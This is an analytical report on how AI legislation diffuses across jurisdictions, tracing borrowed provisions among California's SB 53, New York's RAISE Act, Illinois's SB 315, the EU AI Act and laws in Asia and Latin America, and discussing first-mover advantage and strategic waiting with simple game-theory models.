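New York's legislature cut yearly independent audits and whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act before California's SB 53 had its final form, so SB 53 can't have caused those cuts. MultiState explains that the legislature removed both in early amendments, and that Bores's office thought existing labour law already protected most whistleblowers. The text that passed in June contains neither. Cooley nevertheless lists both among the things that later amendments removed, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for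 AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the audits as part of the law that Hochul signed.

The 72-hour rule in New York's RAISE Act comes from SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it had happened. Both versions of the RAISE Act use nearly the same wording. In December 2025, New York kept this rule rather than adopt the one in the law California had since enacted.

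### Illinois borrows from both

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Springfield Business Journal described it as modelled on the California and New York measures, and the drafts show that Illinois legislators used California's text. In February, Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced a bill of the same name, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), which would have set up a public computing cluster called ILCompute. California's SB 53 has a cluster called CalCompute. Another draft from the Illinois General Assembly repeats SB 53's finding that smaller companies' models may need legislation in future. New York's act has neither the cluster nor the finding, so these passages must have come from California's text, directly or through another copy.

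SB 315 takes the 10^26 threshold, the $500 million revenue line and the definition of catastrophic risk that California and New York share. Where the two differ, it mostly takes the stricter rule, judging by the summary in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026):

- From New York come the 72-hour deadline, the penalties of $1 million and $3 million, and the ownership statements, which Illinois wants renewed every year.
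- From California come the protections for employees who report dangers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries to directors, as going beyond California's approach. SB 53 already requires all of it.

The main addition is an annual audit by an independent auditor, which each large frontier developer must arrange from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The lead auditor signs a report that covers the developer's compliance, any material departures from the rules and its internal controls. The developer must publish a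 summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

The auditor checks compliance with the act's framework requirements, which is narrower than checking whether a model is safe. A company with a vague framework could pass easily. Still, the audit fills a gap in the text that Illinois borrowed. California and New York can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but they rely largely on the developer's own reports, or on an employee speaking up, to learn of violations.

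Audit requirements had also been proposed before 2026. SB 1047 would have required annual audits, with a report on internal controls and a lead auditor's signature. The first version of the RAISE Act had an audit clause, and Newsom's expert group endorsed independent assessment of risks. In January 2026 MultiState predicted that safety advocates would try to add audits to the existing laws. The audit clause, the most distinctive part of Illinois's law, thus revives a proposal that legislators or governors in two other states had rejected. A researcher who compared only enacted laws would conclude that it originated in Illinois.

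### The path of one number

The threshold of 10^26 operations has been copied more widely than any of the wording around it. It entered American policy on 30 October 2023 in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, which required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The figure was meant to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own criteria.

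California's SB 1047 adopted the compute threshold in 2024 and, by the time it passed, had added a second test, a training cost above $100 million. New York's legislature used both tests in June 2025. SB 53 kept the compute threshold, dropped the cost test and added a revenue threshold for its heavier duties. New York adopted that version in its amendments, and Illinois followed.

The phrase "integer or floating-point operations" was copied along with it. Researchers usually measure training only in floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers with a movable decimal point, so the mention of integers is distinctive enough to identify related texts. The phrase appears in the executive order, SB 1047, SB 53, both versions of the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

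President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before any state had enacted the number. California's legislature had already put it in a bill, and the states no longer needed the federal text. Federal policy could still change the number through SB 53, which requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model every year and to align them with any definition in federal law or regulation that fits the act's purposes.

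South Korea uses 10^26 as well. Its AI Framework Act left the figure to an enforcement decree, which applies the act's safety duties to systems that were trained with at least that many operations and meet further criteria. The decree took effect with the act in January 2026, a year after Trump revoked the American order. The number alone doesn't show whether Korean officials took it from the order, from California or from the wider policy discussion in which it had become familiar. Two governments could also choose a round power of ten independently, so a shared threshold is weaker evidence of copying than a repeated sentence.

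The EU's negotiators settled on their lower figure, 10^25, in December 2023, less than six weeks after Biden's order, so they had the American number available. Outside estimates at the time were that OpenAI had used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, then the leading model. By those estimates, the EU threshold covered GPT-4, which was already on the market, while the American threshold was too high to cover any known model.

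The two thresholds also have different legal effects, so agreeing on one number would not be enough to align the laws. Under the American state laws, a model at or below 10^26 is not a frontier model, and the acts impose no duties for it. Under the AI Act, a model above 10^25 is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The developer can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold without reopening the whole act, whereas California's department can only recommend a change to the legislature.

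### Joint drafting in the multistate working group

Several of the main state bills on high-risk uses of AI came out of the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, in which legislators from more than 40 states discussed definitions and approaches. Connecticut state senator James Maroney led the group, and the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank that also counts AI bills, convened it.

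Bills in Connecticut, Colorado, Virginia and Texas shared a basic design. They separated *developers*, who build an AI system, from *deployers*, who use it. They applied to high-risk systems that influence "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Developers and deployers both had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats people.

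The bills fared very differently:

| State | Bill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | SB 2 | Passed the Senate in 2024 and again in 2025; died in the House both times after Governor Ned Lamont objected |
| Colorado | SB 24-205 | Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024; the state later postponed it |
| Virginia | HB 2094 | Passed the legislature; Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025 |
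| Texas | HB 1709, replaced by HB 149 | Governor Greg Abbott signed a much narrower act in June 2025 |

Maroney's bill was before Connecticut's legislature in February 2024, two months before Colorado's sponsors introduced theirs. Colorado came first because its House agreed to the bill and its governor signed it despite reservations. A researcher who had only the enacted laws and their dates would therefore wrongly conclude that Colorado invented the design. The resemblance between the two bills also doesn't show that Colorado copied Connecticut, since legislators from both states had been working on the same ideas in the same group.

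Local politics still changed the jointly drafted bills. The Texas sponsor, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, began with a bill close to Colorado's and replaced it in March 2025. The final act dropped the general duty of care and most of the paperwork for private companies. It forbids a short list of intentional misuses, including using AI to discriminate unlawfully. Almost none of the wording shared at introduction remained at enactment, the reverse of what happened in New York.

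Critics of the arrangement accused the Future of Privacy Forum of steering states towards heavy, European-style regulation. The Forum, which maintained that it was neutral on the bills, withdrew as convener. Openly copying another state's law carries less risk of such accusations, because a governor can point to a statute that elected officials have already debated and passed. Hochul did so when she presented the RAISE Act as building on California's framework.

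### A definition from the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has supplied much of the wording that laws around the world use to define AI. Its November 2023 definition is almost identical to the one in the EU AI Act. Both describe a machine-based system that has "explicit or implicit objectives" and infers from its input what to produce. The outputs may be content, predictions, decisions or recommendations, and they can affect "physical or virtual environments".

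The obvious reading is that the EU copied the OECD, and the AI Act supports it up to a point. Its twelfth recital, part of the explanatory preamble, calls for a definition closely aligned with the work of international organisations. But successive drafts show words moving in both directions:

1. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system by its "human-defined objectives". The outputs were predictions, recommendations or decisions.
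2. In April 2021 the European Commission's proposal kept the human-defined objectives and added "content" to the outputs. It covered only software made with techniques on an attached list.
3. In December 2022 the Council's version described a system that "infers" how to achieve its objectives.
4. In June 2023 the European Parliament's version dropped the list of techniques and used both "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments".
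5. In November 2023 the OECD adopted a revision with all of these elements, a month before EU negotiators reached their deal.
6. In 2024 the final AI Act followed the OECD's new wording, with small changes to the parts on autonomy and on adapting after deployment.

Most of the new elements in the OECD's revision had therefore appeared first in a public EU draft. This doesn't prove that the EU wrote the definition. Most EU countries belong to the OECD and the Commission takes part in its work, so members of the European Parliament may have been using wording they knew the OECD was considering. To some extent, the EU and the OECD drafted the shared source together.

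The OECD's 2023 wording reached New York through California. The bill that New York passed in June 2025 used the OECD's 2019 definition, which refers to human-defined objectives and which Congress had written into a federal statute in 2020. California's SB 53 follows the 2023 wording in its definition of an AI model. When Hochul's office replaced the bill with California's text, New York's definition changed from the OECD's old one to its new one, although nobody in the reported negotiations had argued about it. New York's act and the EU AI Act now both describe a system that infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs. This match is not an example of the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad, though a text comparison would find it.

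## Going first: when an early law becomes the model for others

New York could take its text from SB 53 only because California had finished first. *First-mover advantage* in rulemaking is the extra influence a jurisdiction gains over others' rules by acting before them, compared with passing the same law later. A law may also spread because it is well drafted or because companies can't afford to leave its market, and in those cases passing it earlier may have made no difference.

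EU officials hoped that the AI Act would become a model for other governments. When the Council approved the Act in May 2024, it called it the first law of its kind and said it could set a global standard (Crum, 2025, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*). According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*, European policymakers assumed that other governments would follow because the EU had moved first and had a large market.

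### The argument, premise by premise

1. The first law fixes the terms. Later drafters start from its categories and definitions because no others are available.
2. Companies invest in meeting it. They hire staff, build procedures and change products, and most of that money is gone whatever other governments do.
3. Later governments find it costly to depart. A conflicting rule makes companies pay twice, so companies lobby for a compatible one.

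If all three hold, later laws should resemble the first.

A law can become a model for others while it is still a draft. Brazil's lower house passed an AI bill in September 2021, five months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, and the legislator in charge of the bill named the EU's efforts as the main inspiration for changes to it. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) report this case in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, the most detailed early forecast of the Act's influence. They expected the EU to benefit from its published drafts even if a smaller jurisdiction passed a law sooner.

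The second premise depends on when a law's duties apply. The AI Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, and companies have little reason to spend heavily on duties that are still years away. Developers of general-purpose models have had to comply with theirs since August 2025, so the premise is much stronger for them.

The third premise is the weakest, because not every departure from the first law is costly for companies. They face real costs if a government requires something that EU law forbids, but almost none if it only requires less, since a company that meets the stricter rules already meets the looser ones. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect later laws to be compatible with the first, but not as strict.

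### Bradford's conditions, applied to frontier models

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article. Her theory gives five conditions under which companies carry EU rules into other markets, and being first to legislate is not one of them. Siegmann and Anderljung adapted the conditions for AI, mostly with high-risk systems in mind. Frontier models meet some of the conditions better than others.

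*Market size* is the easiest condition to meet. A company may abandon a small market to avoid expensive rules, but the EU has about 450 million people, and the leading American developers all sell there. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025 but stayed in the market. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) puts Europe's share of Meta's revenue at roughly a quarter.

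*Regulatory capacity* means the ability to write workable rules, detect violations and punish them. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Siegmann and Anderljung were less sure about staffing. They cited a 2021 finding about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland's regulator remained unresolved. The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models itself, which avoids that bottleneck. But it has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, so this condition is largely untested.

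*Strict standards* matter because companies carry EU rules abroad only if those rules go further than others in some respect, and they do in several. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes a Code of Practice under which a developer must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework within five business days of confirming it. The developer must also hold back or withdraw a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. New York's RAISE Act has neither rule. But New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, while the Code gives them ten days to report one that has caused a death. Illinois will require independent audits. A company that wants a single worldwide procedure has to follow the strictest rule on each point, and some of those rules now come from American states.

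*Targets that cannot move away* are usually consumers. The AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, so a company can't escape it by moving its headquarters, as it can with a tax. But a developer can still delay or withhold a product. In 2024, Meta's licence for its image-processing Llama 3.2 models excluded people and companies based in the EU. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation, and the main dispute concerned privacy law. Developers have less reason to build a model around European rules if they can sell it elsewhere for months before offering it in Europe.

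*Products that cannot be split by market* are the last condition. Siegmann and Anderljung express it as an inequality. A company that has decided to stay in the EU will sell its EU-compliant product elsewhere too if

*R*₁ − *V*₁ > *R*₂ − *V*₂ − *F* − *D*

where the left side is for selling the compliant product outside the EU and the right side is for selling a separate version there. *R* is revenue outside the EU and *V* is the running cost of compliance. *F* is the fixed cost of making the separate version comply with other countries' rules, and *D* is the cost of maintaining two products. The fixed cost of meeting EU rules doesn't appear, because the company has already paid it.

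Suppose a company could earn €100 million abroad from a separate version with no compliance costs, or €97 million from the compliant version, which would cost €1 million to keep compliant. The company will sell the compliant version everywhere if maintaining two products would cost more than €4 million.

For a frontier model, *D* depends on what the rule affects. Training a second model for a different market could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a rule that changes training will usually affect users worldwide. But a developer can add a label, or a notice that the user is talking to a machine, in only some places at almost no cost. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for duties closely tied to training, such as risk assessment and the security of a model's weights.

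Even with AI companies' safety frameworks, it is hard to show that the EU AI Act has changed what companies do outside the EU. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI did so that December, before the EU had adopted the Act. Both frameworks applied worldwide from the beginning, so their worldwide scope can't be an effect of the Act, though later changes to them might be.

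### Traces in privacy policies

Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found "only faint traces" of the AI Act in developers' privacy policies and related documents. For *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, they collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents from 11 developers in five countries. They compared successive versions sentence by sentence and checked the 3,463 edits against a timeline of product launches and regulatory actions. Only Mistral, a French company, mentioned the Act, in a document about who is responsible for which duties.

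The GDPR had left much clearer traces in developers' policies. Five developers, including China's DeepSeek, identified a "data controller", a term from that law. But some of the GDPR's influence was limited to Europe. In August 2024, the Irish regulator took the social network X to court over training the chatbot Grok on Europeans' data. Grok's developer, xAI, then added a European section to its policy and later moved European rights into a separate addendum, so companies can evidently split this kind of document by market.

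The study is weak evidence against a Brussels effect for frontier models because it ends in August 2025, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Those duties mostly concern technical documentation, copyright and safety, which companies would not normally cover in a privacy policy. Tao and colleagues also found developers replacing the names of particular laws with phrases such as "applicable laws", so counting how often policies name a law will miss some of its influence.

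Evidence that companies comply with the rules would not show that they agree with them. Mei and Broyde object that Bradford treats compliance as endorsement when companies are mostly trying to avoid fines and exclusion. If they are right, companies may drop EU practices in other markets as soon as it becomes cheap to do so.

### Working institutions matter more than announcements

A government can announce a law first and still have little influence if it has nobody to administer the law. *Making Global Markets* (Farrell and Newman, 2010) uses *relative sequencing*, the order in which jurisdictions develop their domestic institutions, to explain who has bargaining strength over international rules.

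The best illustration comes from medicines and cosmetics, which Bach and Newman (2008) compared across the United States and Europe in *Governing Lipitor and Listerine*. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over medicines in 1938. The FDA inspected foreign factories and made foreign companies follow the same approval process as American ones. The United States dominated international rules for medicines until European regulators caught up in the 1990s.

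In cosmetics the positions were reversed. The United States mostly let the industry regulate itself, while the EU kept binding lists of permitted and prohibited ingredients. The South American countries of Mercosur adopted the European definition of cosmetics in the late 1990s. Japan moved towards the European model in 2001, and the ten countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations adopted the EU's ingredient lists in 2003. Many American companies found it cheaper to follow EU standards everywhere.

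The comparison is useful because the same two large markets had opposite roles in the two industries, so market size alone can't explain who led. Bach and Newman point to regulatory capacity, which they measure by a regulator's staff and expertise, its power to punish, and how far one body controls the whole market. They predict three outcomes:

- If one major market has much more capacity than the others, it will impose its rules on foreign companies.
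- If several have it, their regulators will cooperate.
- If none has it, or those that have it don't use it, companies will set their own practices.

For frontier models, different governments hold different parts of this capacity. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models since 2023 but can't punish anyone. The EU has centralised powers and large fines, but they are new. California could enforce its law before the EU could, but that law is narrower. China came before all three, with binding rules on recommendation algorithms by early 2022 and an agency to enforce them. It has had little influence on foreign developers, probably because, as Siegmann and Anderljung note, global companies that operate in China already make separate products for it. Under sequence theory, the EU therefore has no clear lead on frontier models, despite its early proposal.

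### Which laws outside Europe took the model

The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI into tiers, usually described as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. It bans the top tier, puts heavy duties on high-risk systems before anyone can sell them, and backs both with large fines. Another country can borrow the whole structure or only the vocabulary of risk, and four texts from Asia and Latin America show the range.

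| Country | Text | Shared with the EU AI Act | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence, passed December 2025, in force March 2026 | Risk levels, banned acts, conformity assessment of high-risk systems, separate duties for providers and deployers | Three risk levels; existing systems get 12 months to comply, or 18 in health, education and finance |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023, as the Senate passed it in December 2024 | Banned uses, a list of high-risk uses, impact assessments, extra duties for some general-purpose models | Broader rights for affected people; payment for copyrighted training material; lower fines |
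| South Korea | AI Framework Act, in force January 2026 | Extra duties for listed sensitive uses, labels on AI-generated content, a compute threshold for safety duties | No banned uses, no compulsory assessment by an outside body, fines of at most 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, passed May 2025 | Almost nothing | No risk levels, banned uses or fines |

Vietnam and Brazil borrowed the EU AI Act's risk-based structure. An autumn 2025 draft of Vietnam's law had four risk levels, beginning with "unacceptable", and the final version moved the prohibitions into a separate list. The draft is better evidence of borrowing than the final law, because any government might sort systems into high, medium and low risk without copying the EU.

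Brazil has the best-documented link to the EU, but it also shows that a bill can take inspiration from the EU without adopting the European structure. The bill that the lower house passed in 2021 left AI to existing sector regulators, even though its sponsor credited the EU. The Senate's later bill is much closer to the European structure, but its maximum fine of 50 million reais, or 2% of revenue in Brazil, matches the limits in Brazil's own data protection law. The EU can fine a company up to 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice. According to Crum, the GDPR inspired Brazil's data protection law, so some European influence probably reached the bill indirectly.

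South Korea is an intermediate case. Its list of "high-impact" uses includes hiring, loans, medical devices and biometric analysis in criminal investigations, all of which the EU also treats as high-risk in at least some circumstances. Operators need a risk management plan and human oversight. A 2023 Korean draft used the term "high-risk", which legislators later replaced. The act shares some of the EU law's structure but is much weaker, because it bans no uses and its fines are so small.

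Japan rejected the model. Its act defines AI by the human abilities it substitutes for, such as reasoning and judgement, rather than by the OECD definition that the EU shares. The government may investigate harmful uses and give advice, and it must write guidelines in line with international norms. Japanese ministers said they wanted Japan to be the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI.

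Elsewhere, the EU AI Act's vocabulary has spread further than its duties. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy shares some language with the Act, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026). But its risk categories are environmental risks, system-level risks such as bias, structural risks such as unemployment, and risks to African values. A Nigerian bill requires risk assessment but sets no risk levels. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* cites Chile as an example of a legislature emulating the Act.

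*Burying the Brussels Effect*, a paper from the Washington think tank CEPA, concludes that the EU AI Act has inspired few similar laws. It names Peru as the exception and finds similar drafts only in Canada and Brazil. Vietnam also belongs on the list, while Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. Still, far fewer countries have followed the Act than followed the GDPR.

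Under the GDPR, companies can send personal data from the EU to another country without special authorisation if the European Commission finds that country's privacy law adequate. A country that copies the AI Act gets no equivalent access for its AI companies, so governments lack one of the strongest reasons to adopt the whole law and are free to choose the parts they like. Crum prefers to describe this as *experimentalist governance*, in which jurisdictions facing the same uncertainty watch each other and copy selectively. That description fits the Asian laws better than the idea of a single global standard does.

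### How the 2022 forecast has fared

Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that parts of the Act would spread through both companies and foreign legislation. They thought companies were most likely to apply its rules worldwide to medical devices, software for hiring and managing workers, and some general-purpose models. Nobody can judge the prediction for devices and hiring software, because the relevant duties don't apply yet.

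Their predictions about governments have been moderately accurate. They singled out Brazil early. They doubted that the US federal government would copy the Act, and it hasn't. They thought China was more likely to borrow from it than the United States was, but China has no general AI statute to compare. They also considered a "Washington effect" unlikely because they didn't expect the United States to pass stricter rules than the EU, which it hasn't done. However, the 10^26 threshold in state laws came from a presidential order, so a government can evidently supply part of a model without passing a law.

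The forecast was cautious and hard to refute because it counted partial influence as a Brussels effect. Brazil and Vietnam may be enough to confirm it. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act* made the more demanding prediction that, apart from some online platforms, the Act would only moderately shape rules abroad. That prediction has been more accurate for legislation.

### Racing to be first

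A race differs from first-mover advantage because governments race whenever they bring their rules forward to beat others, whether or not winning gains them influence. Smuha (2021), in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, argues that competition to develop AI also produces competition to regulate it, since good rules could build trust and legal certainty and so speed up the technology's use. Zhao (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, goes further, writing that the US, the EU, Britain and China had begun regulating to secure the first-mover advantage. To show that a particular government raced, one would want evidence that it changed its schedule after learning of another's.

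Autumn 2023 looks like the obvious example of governments influencing each other's AI policy. On 30 October, President Biden signed his executive order on AI, and the G7 group of rich democracies published a voluntary code of conduct for developers. Britain opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park two days later. EU negotiators reached their deal on the AI Act on 9 December.

Officials wanted their own jurisdictions to lead on AI regulation. In June the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. At the signing of the order, Vice-President Kamala Harris said American actions would "serve as a model for international action". Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, welcomed the G7 code and called the EU a regulatory frontrunner. After the December deal, the commissioner Thierry Breton celebrated the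 EU as the first continent with clear rules on AI.

About the timing itself they said something else. The White House described the order as supporting and complementing both the G7's work and the British summit. None of these statements mentions moving a date to get ahead of another government. Most of the schedule was also public well in advance:

- The G7 began its work in May 2023 and planned to finish by the end of the year.
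- Sunak announced the summit in June, and his government fixed the dates in August.
- The White House said in July that it was preparing an order.
- EU negotiators wanted a deal before the European elections of June 2024.

The summit may well have given Washington a deadline, since Harris was to speak in London that week and a signed order would give her something to present. If so, the summit influenced the order's timing, but this was closer to coordination around a known event than to a race. ChatGPT's release the previous November also helped prompt all of these measures. Officials' statements are good evidence of rivalry over credit, but much weaker evidence that rivalry changed the dates.

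More than one government can claim to have been first. South Korea's science ministry presented its act as the world's second comprehensive AI law, after the EU's, but the Korean act applied to most high-risk uses before the EU's did. Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation* suggests that governments behind in the technology have the most to gain from proposing rules early, because rules may give them leverage that their companies don't.

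### Early mistakes and the chance to correct them

The main objection to going first is that an early law locks in mistakes. *The UK has a late-mover advantage in AI regulation*, a 2024 guest article in UKTN, compares the EU to the hare in the fable for rushing into detailed rules for something it didn't understand. The claim about mistakes can be checked against the drafts of the EU's AI Act.

The EU's 2021 proposal had at least two serious problems. It required the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete", which Siegmann and Anderljung considered close to technically impossible. It also had no specific duties for general-purpose models, which dominated the debate two years later. Legislators fixed both problems before adoption. The final text requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", and it has a chapter on general-purpose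 models. Publishing a draft early gave the EU some influence and still left three years for corrections. A foreign government that copies the draft without following later changes runs a greater risk of keeping its mistakes.

Defenders of early legislation can point to the Act's review clause and to the Commission's power to update the list of high-risk uses without a new law. These provisions make correction possible but not automatic. Companies that have paid to meet a rule may prefer to keep it, especially if it burdens new competitors more. This is an example of what Farrell and Newman call *policy feedback*, in which a policy changes the interests of the people who later decide on it. The AI Omnibus, the largest correction so far, did not come from a scheduled review.

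A review clause also corrects only the law that contains it. If the EU changes its list of high-risk uses, Vietnam's list stays the same until Vietnam changes it. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, more than a dozen countries adopted versions of the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, although it had led to little litigation in Europe. Almada and Radu (2024) argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that the AI Act relies on the methods of product safety law, which are poorly suited to protecting fundamental rights, so countries that copy it could spread the EU's technique while weakening the values behind it. Amending the Act would fix this abroad only if those countries also adopted the amendments.

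## Waiting: why a government holds back until others act

A government can avoid copying another country's early mistakes by letting that country go first. *Strategic waiting* means holding off on a law because of what another government is doing or may do. From outside, it can look like a lack of interest in the law.

### What would end the wait

A government that is *waiting to learn* doesn't yet know whether a rule works. It wants to see whether companies comply with another jurisdiction's version, what compliance costs them and whether the rule prevents any harm. Good results there would persuade it to act.

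Another government may already know which rule it wants but fear adopting it alone. If it legislates while others don't, companies may delay their products there or invest elsewhere. It would act as soon as enough other governments had committed themselves, even if none of them had results to show.

*Plain inaction* means the government would have no law regardless of what happened abroad, perhaps because it thinks existing law is good enough or because its bill ran out of time.

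A government may wait to learn more about the technology, regardless of what other governments do. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, argued against rushing to regulate AI because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. That argument would apply equally if no other country had been considering an AI law, so it isn't evidence of diffusion.

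### Why fewer governments experiment when they can watch

*A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) sets out the standard account of waiting to learn. In the model, governments range from liberal to conservative, and each chooses between an existing policy known to all and a new one whose effectiveness is unknown. They all know how liberal or conservative both policies are. A government that tries the new policy learns after one period how well it works, and can then keep it or return to the old one.

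In one of the model's two versions, governments learn only from their own experience. Strongly ideological governments then choose the policy closer to their views, however well it works. Only moderate governments experiment, because they would keep a policy from the other side if it proved effective.

In the other version, governments can also see each other's results, and fewer of them experiment. A government that tries the policy bears all the risk of failure, while every government gets the information. According to Wikisum's *Volden, Ting, and Carpenter*, a set of graduate students' notes, the governments still willing to experiment fall within a narrower ideological range. The rest *free-ride*, meaning they benefit from others' experiments without running one themselves. McCann (2014), in *Innovation Choices and Diffusion Patterns*, also interprets the model as one in which states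 can learn from others' experiments or free-ride on them.

A simpler model by Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. An experiment costs *k* and succeeds with probability *p*, and success is worth 1. A government on its own should experiment if *p* > *k*. Now suppose that an identical neighbour is already experimenting. A second experiment helps only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails, so the government should experiment only if

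*p*(1 − *p*) > *k*

If *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.3, a government on its own expects to gain 0.5 from an experiment that costs 0.3, so it experiments. If its neighbour is experimenting, the government expects its own experiment to add only 0.25, less than the cost, so it watches instead. But the neighbour could also use the second result, so the two governments together would expect to gain 0.5 from it, more than the cost. Free-riding therefore leads to too few experiments.

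Callander and Harstad found that governments free-ride less when they are less alike, because a neighbour's results are then less useful. In AI, California regulates companies headquartered there, so Britain can't learn much from its experience about whether foreign companies would keep selling to a mid-sized market with strict rules. The EU's experience is more relevant, but enforcement there is only months old, so a government hoping to learn from the results of other countries' frontier laws would have very little evidence yet.

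In the model, governments that expect neighbours to free-ride also deliberately choose policies that those neighbours will find less attractive, even when this leaves them somewhat worse off themselves. There is no known case of this in AI lawmaking, where governments have mostly wanted others to copy them.

Governments do not always free-ride when they can. In *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, Melnick (2025) found that countries' efforts to cut emissions tend to rise together, although each country could leave the work to others. His explanation is that one country's effort also signals to others that a green transition can pay. California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier AI laws within ten months of each other, which looks more like this pattern than like free-riding, though a common cause or coordinated advocacy could also explain the timing.

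Volden and colleagues warn that governments acting independently could have produced much of the accepted evidence for diffusion. Waiting is similarly hard to identify, because a late adopter may have been watching others or may just have been slow. McCann draws some tests from the model. For example, if governments learn from each other, success elsewhere should make adoption more likely, and a moderate government should become more likely to adopt a policy the longer other moderates keep it. AI laws are still too new for researchers to apply either test to them.

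### When waiting needs a binding agreement

A government may also wait because copying a finished law takes less work than writing one, or because acting alone is expensive. The two motives lead to very different results, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that governments A and B each want a rule that is worth 10 to them. Writing the rule subtracts 6 from that value, copying it subtracts 2, and a year's delay subtracts 3. If both write their own rules now, each gets 10 − 6 = 4. If A writes its rule now and B copies it a year later, A gets 4 and B gets 10 − 2 − 3 = 5. If both wait a year and then write their own rules, each gets 10 − 6 − 3 = 1.

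Now suppose companies delay their products wherever a government acts alone, which raises the cost of acting alone from 6 to 11. A government that acts alone then gets 10 − 11 = −1. The other results stay the same.

| What A and B do | Copying case: A's result, B's result | Lone-mover case: A's result, B's result |
|---|---|---|
| Both act now | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| A acts, B waits | 4, 5 | −1, 5 |
| A waits, B acts | 5, 4 | 5, −1 |
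| Both wait | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the copying case, each government would prefer the other to go first. But a government that expects the other to wait should still act, because its payoff is 4 if it acts and 1 if it also waits. Waiting does no harm overall if only one government does it, because their combined payoff is then 9, compared with 8 if both write a rule.

The danger is that both governments wait, and a public timetable is enough to prevent this. Once A has announced that it will act, B can safely plan to copy it. The announcement doesn't need to be enforced, because A's result would fall from 4 to 1 if it waited too.

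In the lone-mover case, each government does better by waiting, whatever the other does. If the other acts, waiting gives 5 instead of 4. If the other waits, waiting gives 1 instead of −1. So both wait and each gets 1, although each would get 4 if both acted. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

An announcement doesn't solve this problem, because each government gains by breaking its promise even if it trusts the other to keep its own. A binding agreement can solve it by penalizing a government that backs out. If the penalty is more than 2, acting is better whatever the other government does.

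The two cases differ in how the extra burden of acting alone compares with the loss from delay. If the other government is going to wait, acting now gives 4 minus the extra burden, while waiting gives 4 minus 3, the loss from a year's delay. A government should therefore act alone if the extra burden is less than 3. In the lone-mover case it is 5, so the government should wait. A minister who opposes acting alone has to believe that the extra burden is high, that delay does little harm, or both.

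### Britain's promised bill

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that month said the government would seek to establish suitable legislation, but it did not list an AI bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law would come in 2025 and would turn companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties.

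In February 2025, three Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers had delayed Britain's AI bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. Ministers had meant to publish it before Christmas but no longer expected to do so before the summer. Two weeks earlier, Vice-President JD Vance had attacked excessive AI regulation at a summit in Paris, and Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration.

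Those anonymous sources are the main evidence that Washington caused the delay. The timing fits their account, but the government said publicly that it was still refining its proposals. Britain also had no American law to wait for, since President Trump had not replaced Biden's revoked order with any rules for developers. If the sources were right, British ministers were adjusting to Washington's opposition to regulation, and no scheduled American decision would have ended their wait.

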